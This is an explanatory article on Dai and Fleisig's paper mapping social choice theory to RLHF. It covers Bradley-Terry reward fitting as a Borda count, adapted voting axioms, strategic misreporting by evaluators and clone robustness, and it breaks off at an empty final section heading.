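# Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF: Dai and Fleisig's Analysis

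## Why compare RLHF with an election?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their outputs. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into a collective decision, and elections are its standard case. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out how far social choice theory applies to RLHF. They posted the paper on 19 April 2024, and it appeared that year at a workshop on Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models at ICLR, one of the large machine learning conferences.

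The paper is a few pages long and has no experiments or theorems. Dai and Fleisig list the differences between the two settings, rewrite three voting axioms so that they apply to RLHF, and argue that distortion, a measure of how much welfare a voting rule can lose, deserves as much attention as axioms. Most of the evidence for and against their analysis comes from theorems by other people, some proved before the paper and many after. One of the earlier theorems shows that, under idealised conditions, the usual way of fitting a reward in RLHF ranks responses exactly as an eighteenth-century voting rule would, which makes the comparison more than an analogy.

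### From comparisons to a reward

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) splits RLHF into three steps. First, people compare outputs, typically by reading a prompt and two responses and picking the better response. Second, developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which is a function that gives any response a numerical score, including responses nobody has judged. It is usually a language model with a new output layer that produces a single number. Third, the developers use reinforcement learning to train the original language model to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

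The comparison with voting is mainly about the middle step. To get from choices to scores, developers need some assumption about how the two relate, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) is the reward of alternative a, and "a ≻ b" means that an evaluator prefers a to b, then

P(a ≻ b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

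The formula equals σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, so only the difference between the two rewards matters. Alternatives with equal rewards are each chosen with probability 50%. An alternative whose reward is higher by 1 is chosen with probability 73%, and one whose reward is higher by 2 with probability 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

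The reward function r has no label for the evaluator, so everyone's choices count as noisy readings of the same function. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes RLHF as based on a ground-truth reward that people's preferences reflect up to noise. If 70% of evaluators pick a over b, then under the Bradley-Terry model the reward for a is about 0.85 higher than for b, and the other 30% could just as well have picked a on another day. But the 0.85 would describe no one's view in a population where 70% always prefer a and 30% always prefer b, and the fit returns the same number for that population.

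Evaluators disagree a lot. Casper and colleagues collected agreement rates from three prominent RLHF projects, ranging from 63% to 77%. Haste and boredom presumably explain some of the mismatches, but we can't tell how many from the rates alone. Dai and Fleisig attribute a good part of them to real disagreement, citing a dataset of safety ratings that Lora Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023. If they are right, the fitted score is a compromise among people who want different things, and it makes sense to ask which compromise it is.

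Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If, say, 80% of the users are from high-income families, most of the feedback is against mentioning the grant, and the chatbot learns to do so seldom. This is slightly more convenient for most users but harms those who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for any factor that, like income here, affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model.

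Siththaranjan and colleagues also found the effect in real data, using Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In half of its comparisons, evaluators chose the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half they chose the more harmless one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on the whole. They then used each model to score pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The harmlessness model scored the harmful response higher on 3.7% of prompts, the helpfulness model on 52.4%, and the combined model on 25.1%. The combined model's rate resulted from fitting it to the mixed data, and nobody had chosen that rate as the right balance between the two aims.

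Dai and Fleisig divide the work of a reward model into two problems: generalising from people's judgments to outputs they never saw, and combining judgments that conflict. They argue that RLHF researchers have worked almost entirely on generalisation. Social choice theorists have studied how to combine conflicting judgments for decades.

### Five voters, three colours

A voting rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective result. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how much the result depends on the rule. Five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

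The Borda count, which takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, gives a colour 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each third. Red gets 2·2 + 3·1 = 7 points, blue gets 3·2 = 6, and green gets 2. Red wins. The same totals come from adding up head-to-head votes, without anyone's full ranking, which matters here because head-to-head votes are what RLHF collects:

| | Votes against red | Votes against blue | Votes against green | Borda score |
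| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Blue's row, however, shows that blue beats both red and green by 3 votes to 2. An alternative that beats every other alternative in a pairwise majority vote is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, a contemporary of Borda. Blue is the Condorcet winner in this election, but it comes second.

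Whether that is a defect depends on what one wants from the rule. Red's supporters can point out that nobody ranks red last, while two people in five rank blue last. Blue's supporters can reply that most people rank blue first, and that red wins only because green, which has no chance of winning, is on the ballot. Without green, blue would win 3 to 2, even though nobody had changed their mind about red or blue.

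There is no fact about the best colour that would settle this, so social choice theorists compare voting rules by axioms, which are properties a rule should have, stated without reference to a correct answer. "If there is a Condorcet winner, select it" is an axiom, and the Borda count violates it. Other rules have other faults, and the choice of rule can decide the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give a set of 23 ballots over three alternatives on which the Borda count, instant-runoff voting and the ranked pairs method each elect a different winner.

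### Bradley-Terry fitting as a Borda count

The link to RLHF is a theorem. Suppose the developers have unlimited comparisons, so that they know exactly what share of the population prefers any response to any other. Suppose also that they may give each response whatever score they like. Then the scores that fit best under Bradley-Terry rank the responses in order of their Borda scores. (With many alternatives it is convenient to define Borda(y) as the probability that a random evaluator prefers y to a randomly drawn response. With the five voters above, this gives the same order as counting points.)

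Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, prove it in a few lines. Fix a prompt and draw pairs of responses y and z from some distribution. The quantity to minimise is the average over those pairs of

−P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))

where P(y ≻ z) is now the actual share of the population that prefers y to z, whether or not it follows the Bradley-Terry formula. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score r(y) is zero. Working that out gives, for every y,

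average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z) = Borda(y)

So the best fit matches each response's average win rate, even where it mispredicts individual contests. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over z. Every term rises with t, so f does too, and the equation above becomes Borda(y) = f(r(y)). One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

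For the five voters, the fitted rewards are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green, though only the differences between them matter. With these rewards, the Bradley-Terry formula gives about a 58% chance that a voter prefers red to blue, but only 40% of the voters do. No three rewards can match all three contests, and the best fit ranks red above blue, contrary to the majority, because this brings it closer to red's unanimous win over green.

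The result is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for average win rates to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, but like Zermelo, they assumed that preferences actually follow the formula. Halpern and colleagues credit the theorem in roughly its present form to Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought it to RLHF and added a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists.

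Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked it on a toy problem where the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone values an alternative a below 0.8 at exactly a. From 0.8 upward, half the population values it at 2a and the other half at 0. The average utility is a for every alternative, so the best alternative on average is 1. The Borda score rises to about 0.9 just before 0.8, then drops to around 0.5 because half the population ranks the alternatives from there upward last. The rewards learned from simulated comparisons closely followed the Borda score, including the drop.

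Real reward models meet neither condition of the theorem. Their developers have only a sparse sample of comparisons, and one set of parameters produces every score, so adjusting one score changes others. This can make the reward model lose properties that the Borda count has, including unanimity. Even cleaning the data can change the voting rule, though probably few of the people who do it think of it that way. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers reduce the labels for each pair to the majority's answer before fitting. The fitted model then ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. This is the Copeland rule, under which blue beats red.

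Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as rewarding breadth of acceptability. A response does well if most people rank it above most of its rivals, and a response that divides people does badly even with majority support. One could call the result consensus or blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues raise a separate concern that evaluators can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three blue voters pretended to like red least, blue would win with 6 points to green's 5 and red's 4.

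### Where the comparison came from

Several overlapping groups arrived at social choice within about a year. In July 2023 Casper and colleagues listed the use of a single reward function for a diverse society among RLHF's fundamental problems, by which they meant problems that no method still recognisable as RLHF could fully solve. When preferences differ, they wrote, "the majority wins", and they pointed to social choice as one place to look for remedies. (The colour example shows that this is not quite right. With only two alternatives the majority wins, but with three it can lose.)

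That October, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) approached the matter through intellectual history in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. They listed assumptions that RLHF practitioners make, including that a single model can successfully represent many users by aggregating their preferences. They challenged this assumption with impossibility results in the tradition of Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no way of combining rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking conditions unless it makes one voter a dictator. Dai and Fleisig call it naive to conclude from this that public input into AI systems is hopeless, since which conditions are worth having depends on the decision at hand.

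On 6–8 December 2023, Vincent Conitzer, Jobst Heitzig and Wesley Holliday held a workshop at Berkeley, SC4AI'23, that brought together voting theorists and people who train language models. Nathan Lambert, the first author of the October paper, attended mostly to meet other machine learning researchers. Lambert later admitted in Interconnects' *Stop "reinventing" everything to solve alignment* that he'd had "no idea" that whole subfields of economics studied the problems RLHF researchers were running into. The position paper by Conitzer and colleagues, including Lambert, drew on the workshop's discussions and argues that social choice should guide how developers collect and combine feedback.

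Dai and Fleisig are not on the workshop's list of participants, and they describe the position paper as concurrent work. But they had close ties to that group and thank two participants, Paul Gölz and Nika Haghtalab, as well as two of the three researchers who had just brought the Borda theorem to RLHF. In the abstract of their ICLR version, they wrote that differences between voting and RLHF "prevent well-known technical results in social choice from immediately applying to RLHF".

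## Where does RLHF differ from an election?

Dai and Fleisig find that RLHF differs from an election in four ways: what people choose between, what they submit, what the process must produce, and how to judge the result. A city electing a mayor from five candidates and a company training a chatbot can illustrate these differences.

In the city election, only the five candidates can win, and voters can find out about all of them. When a user asks the chatbot to explain fractions to a ten-year-old, there are too many possible answers to list, and an evaluator sees only two. But answers can be similar. If two explanations both use slices of pizza, a judgment of one is some evidence about the other.

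Social choice theorists often assume that every voter ranks every candidate. In RLHF, one evaluator may compare two explanations of fractions while another compares two answers about income tax, and they may never judge the same text. Developers often pick the prompts by hand, and the evaluators may not resemble the users. Mishra (2023) noted in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that about half of OpenAI's evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals.

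The city only has to choose one mayor, while the company needs a reward model that can score answers nobody has written yet. To do the same, the election would have to produce a measure of quality for the five candidates and for anyone who might stand later.

Social choice theorists judge a voting rule by the axioms it satisfies or by its distortion, while RLHF researchers judge a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons it was not fitted to, or by how well a language model trained on it performs. Predictive accuracy is not a neutral standard when people disagree. For the five voters and three colours, the fitted order of red, blue, green correctly predicts 10 of the 15 head-to-head votes, while blue, red, green predicts 11. Testing for accuracy therefore favours siding with the majority on each pair, which is one contested way to combine preferences.

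The trained language model, which researchers call the policy, appears in Dai and Fleisig's comparison only in this last entry, and everything they go on to define concerns the reward model. Halpern and colleagues put the policy first. In their view a reward model matters only through the policy it leads to, and a reward model with good properties need not lead to a policy that has them. In the standard set-up, the best policy gives response y a probability proportional to

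π_base(y) · exp(β · r(y))

where π_base(y) is its probability under the original model, and β is larger when the penalty for drifting is weaker. Suppose the original model is equally likely to answer "red" or "blue", and use the fitted rewards, which put red about 0.3 ahead. With β = 1, the trained model says "red" about 1.4 times as often as "blue". With β = 10, it says "red" about 20 times as often. A narrow lead, against the wishes of three voters in five, has become near-certainty.

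### Prompts, responses and preference vectors

Dai and Fleisig define an alternative as a prompt together with a response, because developers want a single reward function for all prompts, even though evaluators only compare responses to the same prompt. This would be odd in an election, as if voters in Lyon and Osaka each ranked their own candidates for mayor, and officials then placed all the candidates on one scale.

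The comparisons cannot place responses to different prompts on a common scale. The fit depends only on differences in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt about fractions leaves those differences unchanged, so the model fits the data equally well. One therefore can't tell from the data whether a good explanation of fractions deserves a higher score than a good answer about tax. This doesn't affect the policy, because the extra 5 multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor, which cancels, but it matters to anyone who compares scores across prompts. Dai and Fleisig assume that a reasonable comparison exists between any two alternatives.

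The candidates could be defined in other ways. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, mention single answers, question-answer pairs and even the language models that wrote the answers. Conitzer and colleagues consider every possible setting of a network's parameters, which no evaluator could judge, as well as every possible response to a given prompt and probability distributions over responses. On a controversial question, any single answer leaves something out, so it might be fairer for a model to vary its answers.

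Dai and Fleisig then turn their description into a formal model. Each alternative is a vector a of d numbers that describe its features. Each evaluator i has a preference vector θᵢ, also of length d, which says how much that person cares about each feature. The evaluator's reward for a is the inner product

⟨θᵢ, a⟩ = θᵢ₁a₁ + θᵢ₂a₂ + … + θᵢ_d a_d

The evaluators are not a fixed electorate. Their preference vectors come from a population, which may share one norm or contain several distinct groups.

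*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same linear rewards. The following example takes its numbers from one of the paper's proofs, with the two features named detail and warmth. Ana cares only about detail, so her vector is (1, 0), and Ben cares only about warmth, so his is (0, 1). Response a has features (½, ½) and response b has (¾, 0).

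| | Ana's reward | Ben's reward | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Response b | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |

Dai and Fleisig define a "preference modeling voting rule" as a function f that gives any feature vector a real-valued score, representing the population's assessment of the alternative with those features (Definition 2.1). Averaging is one example. It also gives a score of 0.6 to a new response with features (0.6, 0.6), although neither Ana nor Ben has seen it.

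Dai and Fleisig define a voting rule very loosely. In social choice, a voting rule takes in ballots and returns a result, whereas their f takes in an alternative and returns a score, which makes it closer to the result of an election than to the procedure. They grant that f can be read simply as a reward model, but they call it a voting rule to stress that it both settles disagreements about alternatives people have judged and scores alternatives they haven't.

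The example also illustrates their split between generalising and aggregating. Halpern and colleagues distinguish generalising to new responses, to new prompts and to people outside the sample. If the developers knew Ana's and Ben's vectors exactly, they could predict how each would view any response. They would still have to decide whether to average the two, protect whoever does worse or do something else, and more data would not help them decide.

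The linear form is less restrictive than it looks because rewards only need to be linear in the chosen features, and one can always add features, as Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. Theorists still rely on the linear form, as in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026). The assumption that each person has a fixed preference vector may be weaker. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that evaluators' answers often express no genuine preference. In its experiments on two datasets, removing highly inconsistent evaluators flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

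### Do the impossibility theorems carry over?

Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more alternatives into one collective ranking. Arrow required the collective ranking to put a above b if everyone prefers a to b. He also required the collective order of a and b to depend only on how individuals order those two, a condition called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". The only rules that meet both requirements are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always become the collective ones.

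Mishra applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF in October 2023 and concluded that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model while treating all evaluators equally. This claims too much, because the Borda count treats everyone equally and has no dictator. It does violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the five-voter election, blue overtakes red if blue's three supporters move green above red, even though no voter has changed their ranking of red against blue. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the general lesson of the work that followed Arrow is that avoiding dictators, oligarchies and individual vetoes requires weakening independence.

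Mishra's other argument uses a theorem by Amartya Sen. Suppose at least two people each have the right to decide between two alternatives that are a private matter for them. Then no rule can always respect both people's rights and every unanimous preference. In Sen's example, Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it than leave it unread. Prude's right puts "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it", and Lewd's right puts "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". But both prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so every option loses to another.

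Mishra adapts this to three outputs about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and that its agenda is complicated. Evaluator A ranks them complicated, fascist, not fascist. Evaluator B ranks them not fascist, complicated, fascist. The example does not contain the contradiction Mishra finds in it. Both protected choices go to B, so B's ranking satisfies them, and it also respects the only preference the two evaluators share, for "complicated" over "fascist". Sen's theorem is sound, but it requires two people with rights, and it is not obvious that an evaluator has a private sphere in what a chatbot tells someone else.

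The stronger case is about users, such as a student who does not want to see language they find racist. Mishra infers that RLHF cannot align a model with everyone, and recommends building models for particular groups and disclosing the voting rule. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) also starts from Arrow's theorem but goes further, recommending that models learn the preferences of individual users.

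Dai and Fleisig respond to Arrow's theorem by saying that the properties worth having depend on the decision. This is sensible advice, but it does not prove that RLHF escapes the theorem. They don't say which of Arrow's conditions RLHF can do without, and their linear model does not remove the problem. For any three alternatives whose feature vectors do not lie on one line, each of the six possible rankings has a preference vector that produces it, and Arrow's argument requires no more variety than that. Averaging utilities would avoid the theorem because it uses more information than rankings, but pairwise choices reveal utilities only partly.

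Dai and Fleisig's appendix does more to narrow the problem by distinguishing preferences that can be personalised from judgments that must affect all users. The best way to explain a maths problem is plausibly a preference that can be personalised. If each student can have a different explanation, nobody needs a collective ranking, and Arrow's theorem doesn't apply. How to discuss a conspiracy theory looks more like a judgment that must affect everyone, so the theorem still applies. Dai and Fleisig cite the political theorist David Miller, who argued in 1992 that the Borda count often works well but that key normative decisions might call for majority rule.

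*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) similarly proposes that developers decide, separately for each aspect of the outputs, whether evaluators extend the designers' own judgment, supply evidence about facts, or hold authority as representatives of the public. Arrow's theorem seems most relevant to evaluators with authority. If evaluators are applying the designers' standard, disagreement mostly means that someone has misread it.

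### Making the voting rule explicit

Conitzer and colleagues propose adding a step to RLHF in which developers openly choose the voting rule. In one version, several people rank the responses to each prompt, a voting rule merges their rankings, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. In another, a model first learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate any response. Developers then simulate ratings for a representative sample of the population and combine them. In Dai and Fleisig's terms, the first version aggregates and then generalises, and the second does the reverse. The first needs several rankings per prompt and the second needs information about the evaluators, neither of which ordinary RLHF collects.

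The two papers also disagree about which ideas from voting theory matter. Conitzer and colleagues single out anonymity, strategic voting and independence of clones. Anonymity means that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. They suggest that RLHF might do well to violate it, for example by giving experienced evaluators more weight. (Ordinary RLHF arguably violates it already, since someone who labels twice as many pairs has about twice the influence.)

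Dai and Fleisig set aside two axioms because they see no clear translation to RLHF. Resolvability says that a rule should not produce ties, and the majority axiom says that an alternative which most voters rank first should win. Both are about picking a winner, which is not the main aim of RLHF. Dai and Fleisig also think strategyproofness, which means that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, matters less when there are very many alternatives and the output is a set of scores. By their account, Moritz Hardt and colleagues found that even in simple yes-or-no classification, around 10% of evaluators must coordinate to change a model substantially.

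Conitzer and colleagues worry more about misreporting, because every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards it. They imagine an evaluator who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. The evaluator can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median would stay at 6 whatever he or she reported.

Later theory supports the worry in principle. In the example with Ana and Ben, averaging selects response a, which gives Ana 0.5. If she instead answers as if she disliked warmth, with the vector (1, −1), the average score of a falls to 0.25, b wins with 0.375, and Ana gets 0.75 while Ben gets nothing. Having many alternatives doesn't prevent this, because Ana doesn't have to consider them one by one; she only has to answer consistently as someone with slightly different preferences would.

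Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one evaluator, by feigning a strong interest in a feature nobody cares about, destroys almost all of the welfare the others could have had. This works only because the others' preferences are each weak enough for one exaggerated report to outweigh them all. They also prove that with k evaluators, any strategyproof method delivers at most 1/k of the best achievable average utility in the worst case. This is because strategyproof rules are essentially dictatorships or choices between two fixed options, and a dictator's favourite may be worthless to everyone else.

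Extra assumptions make the trade-off milder. If the policy can adjust each feature independently, taking the feature-by-feature median of the evaluators' estimated preference vectors leaves them little to gain from lying, and less as data accumulate. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that exaggeration also achieves nothing if each choice between two responses gets a separate vote that counts only which response each person picks. None of these results measures whether hired evaluators actually try to steer models. Dai and Fleisig's relaxed attitude may well be right for a large pool of people who don't know one another's views, but it is harder to defend for a small panel with a stake in the outcome.

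Clones, or near-identical alternatives, are a problem even if everyone is honest. A rule is independent of clones if adding one doesn't change how the other alternatives fare. Conitzer and colleagues expect clones to be common among chatbot responses and note that the Borda count handles them badly. Suppose the five voters face four almost identical reds instead of one, and each vote between two reds counts as half a vote for each. Blue gets 3 votes against each red and 3 against green, for a total of 15. Each red gets 2 against blue, 5 against green and 2.5 against each of the other three reds, for a total of 14.5. Blue now leads, although no voter's preferences have changed.

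Procaccia and colleagues proved that standard reward fitting shares this weakness, since adding a response very similar to an existing one can substantially change the learned rewards. To fix this, they weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses is closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-duplicates then share a weight, so the rewards stay stable.

They illustrated this with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of evaluator, who differed in how much they valued food, art and romance. With the standard method, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward at first, but descriptions about art did after the researchers added near-duplicates. The weighted method gave roughly the same rewards both times. The experiment used one prompt and simulated evaluators, and Procaccia and colleagues say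 it does not show how often clones cause trouble in practice. The remedy also depends on a measure of similarity between responses, which Halpern and colleagues note the developers still have to choose.

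## Which voting axioms carry over, and do reward models satisfy them?

Dai and Fleisig place two requirements on any axiom for RLHF. It must apply to scores instead of a single winner. It must also distinguish what holds for the alternatives and evaluators in the training data from what holds for all alternatives and the whole population. A reward model could match every unanimous preference in its training data and still misrank two responses that nobody compared, even if everyone would prefer the same one.

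Dai and Fleisig adapt three classical axioms to RLHF. Unanimity is Arrow's requirement that a should rank above b if everyone prefers a to b. Condorcet consistency requires selecting a Condorcet winner if there is one. Consistency requires that if the electorate splits into groups, and each group alone would elect the same candidate, then the whole electorate elects that candidate too.

In the new versions, ⟨θᵢ, a − b⟩ is how much more voter i values a than b, and f is the scoring function. Each axiom requires f(a) − f(b) > ε under a different condition:

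| Axiom | Condition under which a must outscore b by more than ε |
| --- | --- |
| Unanimity (Definition 3.1) | ⟨θᵢ, a − b⟩ > ε for every voter i in the population |
| Condorcet consistency (Definition 3.2) | The population average of ⟨θᵢ, a − b⟩ is greater than ε |
| Consistency (Definition 3.3) | f_W(a) − f_W(b) > ε for every sufficiently large group W of voters |

Here f_W is the scoring function that the same method would produce from group W alone. Unanimity and Condorcet consistency apply to every possible alternative and voter, including unseen ones.

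The margin ε is there because very small preferences may not matter. If ε is 0.1 and everyone prefers a to b by 0.05, f is allowed to rank b above a. A positive margin also makes the scale of the scores matter, whereas with ε = 0 only the ranking counts. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but it can shrink a gap from just over ε to below it.

### What the definitions require

Dai and Fleisig don't work out the consequences of these definitions, and two of the axioms don't have the effects their names suggest.

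The new Condorcet consistency is about average utility, which can favor a different option than the majority does. Suppose three voters value a over b by 1, 1 and −3. Two of the three prefer a, but the average is −1/3, so for any margin below 1/3 the axiom requires b to score higher. Dai and Fleisig write that the expectation "captures the idea of majority preference", which is true if preference vectors are spread symmetrically around their mean, but not in general.

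Replacing the average with a majority count would not work either, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of voters rank the alternatives a, b, c, another third b, c, a, and the rest c, a, b. Then two-thirds prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer c to a, but no scores can satisfy f(a) > f(b) > f(c) > f(a). Averages can't form such a cycle, and the classical axiom avoids the problem by applying only when one alternative beats each of the others.

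Consistency has a different problem, because every scoring function satisfies it automatically. The whole population is a subset of itself, and surely a sufficiently large one, so if a leads b by more than ε in every large group, it also does so in the whole population. The classical axiom is not trivial because it splits the voters into separate groups and constrains the result when they are combined. One could repair the definition by requiring that if a leads b by more than ε in each of two groups that together make up the population, it also does so overall.

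Unanimity works as intended, but it follows from the new Condorcet consistency, because if every voter's preference for a exceeds ε, the average does too. Read literally, the three axioms therefore reduce to one. With ε = 0, that axiom requires f to rank alternatives by average utility. Distortion, which Dai and Fleisig present as a separate perspective, uses the same standard.

Scoring each alternative with the population's mean preference vector satisfies all three axioms, for every alternative and any margin. It also satisfies the repaired version of consistency, because one alternative's overall lead over another is a weighted average of its leads in the two groups. So the axioms are compatible, and the difficulty is learning that vector, or anything close to it, from comparisons.

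### Linear rewards can reverse a unanimous preference

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied whether reward models fitted to comparisons satisfy the axioms. In their model, called linear social choice, each evaluator ranks a fixed set of responses according to a preference vector, and the method must return a single vector that scores all the responses. This resembles a reward model that keeps a language model's internal features fixed and trains only a final linear layer.

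They proved that a linear reward fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss can violate unanimity, even if every evaluator compares every pair. The same is true of a broad class of convex losses, including the hinge and exponential losses. (According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, the proof contains a wrong vector, but correcting it leaves the theorem intact.)

The original construction has six responses, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) point out in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that four are enough. For example, suppose two evaluators have the preference vector (1, 1), one has (−1, 0), and all three compare every pair of the responses a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1), c = (0, 0) and d = (−0.001, 0.0015). The best-fitting Bradley-Terry vector is about (0.35, 0.17).

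| Response | Value to the (1, 1) evaluators | Value to the (−1, 0) evaluator | Fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 3 | −2 | 0.88 |
| b | 2 | −1 | 0.52 |
| d | 0.0005 | 0.001 | −0.0001 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three evaluators prefer d to c, yet c gets the higher reward. The evaluators split two to one on the other five comparisons, and those five almost completely determine the fitted vector. Turning the vector enough to rank d above c would worsen the fit on those five more than it would improve the fit on this one.

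The result isn't a compromise between the evaluators under any weighting. Any mixture of (1, 1) and (−1, 0) with non-negative weights has a second number at least as large as its first, but here the second is 0.17 and the first is 0.35. The mean vector, (1/3, 2/3), ranks d above c. In general, if there is any change that all evaluators would welcome, a linear reward respects every unanimous preference exactly when its vector is a non-zero mixture of the evaluators' vectors with non-negative weights.

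Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure with a single evaluator. If the evaluator always answers consistently, the developers can make the loss as small as they like by lengthening the evaluator's own vector, so the example fixes the length of the reward vector at 1. Let the evaluator's vector be (0.1, 1) and the responses x = (1, 0), y = (0, 0) and z = (−0.01, 0.01). The evaluator values them at 0.1, 0 and 0.009, and so prefers z to y. The best-fitting vector of length 1 is about (1.00, 0.004), which gives x a reward of 1.00, y a reward of 0 and z a reward of −0.01, and so ranks y above z. The evaluator's own vector, scaled to length 1, ranks all three correctly, but its loss is 1.98, compared with 1.32 for the best fit. The best fit has a lower loss because it predicts the two comparisons involving x with more confidence. When several evaluators disagree, large differences in reward increase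 the loss, so disagreement limits the vector's length even if the developers don't.

The reversed preferences are tiny. In the example with three evaluators, the reversal would not count as a violation if the axiom allowed a margin of ε = 0.01, and the general proofs also rely on pairs of almost identical responses. The proofs don't show how large a unanimous preference such a fit can reverse.

Halpern and colleagues argue that even if unanimity is rare among many evaluators, violating it matters because it means ignoring the strongest possible signal of consensus. Hollender and Kraiczy grant that large groups seldom agree, and apply their results to methods that judge responses by a few written principles, each treated as a voter. If such a method violates unanimity, it can give a response a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic.

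### Majority preferences and majority labels

Pairwise majority consistency, which Ge and colleagues also studied, requires a rule to return the majority's ranking whenever the majority's pairwise preferences form one. In the linear model, the axiom applies only if some linear reward can produce that ranking. Bradley-Terry fitting violates the axiom even when each response's score can be set freely. In the election with five voters and three colours, the majority ranking is blue, red, green, but the fitted scores put red first.

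Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, asked why RLHF works well in practice despite such failures. Their answer is that usually at most one evaluator labels each pair, so the recorded share of votes is 0 or 1. They proved that with such data and unrestricted scores, the fitted scores satisfy pairwise majority consistency and rank a Condorcet winner first.

But one voter's judgment of a pair is a poor guide to the population's. Suppose a different randomly chosen voter judges each pair of colours. Red always beats green, and blue beats each of the others with probability 60%. Blue then wins both its contests with probability 36%, red wins both of its with probability 40%, and the results form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. Red is therefore the Condorcet winner in the data more often than blue, although most voters prefer blue to either alternative. The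 theorem is about recorded ballots, and Dai and Fleisig wanted axioms to distinguish these from the population's views. Real reward models also share parameters across pairs, so single labels on many similar pairs may act much like many labels on one pair, which would bring back the original problem.

If several evaluators label each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend fitting the reward model to the majority's choice, which amounts to the Copeland rule. This secures pairwise majority consistency with both unrestricted scores and linear rewards. But Ge and colleagues proved that any linear method that uses only which side has the majority must sometimes violate unanimity, because linear rewards cannot produce every ranking. For instance, if three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can rank them only in that order or its reverse. When no linear reward can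 produce the majority's ranking, the method has to reverse some majority preference, and its input doesn't show which ones are unanimous.

Ge and colleagues designed a method that satisfies both axioms, called Leximax Copeland subject to PO (PO stands for Pareto optimality, another name for unanimity). It fills the ranking from the top, giving each position to the response with the most majority wins among those that some linear reward can put there without reversing a unanimous preference. In the example with responses a to d, it returns the majority's ranking of a, b, d, c. It doesn't need complete rankings from everyone, since developers can estimate majorities and unanimous preferences from a sample. But it violates separability, a version of consistency for whole rankings.

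Pairwise majority consistency also places no constraint on the ranking when majorities form a cycle. Xiao and colleagues, citing Liu and others, report that even with only three evaluators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. This result depends on a probabilistic model of preferences, since evaluators who all agree never produce a cycle. But average utility always gives a ranking, possibly with ties.

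### Do richer reward models help?

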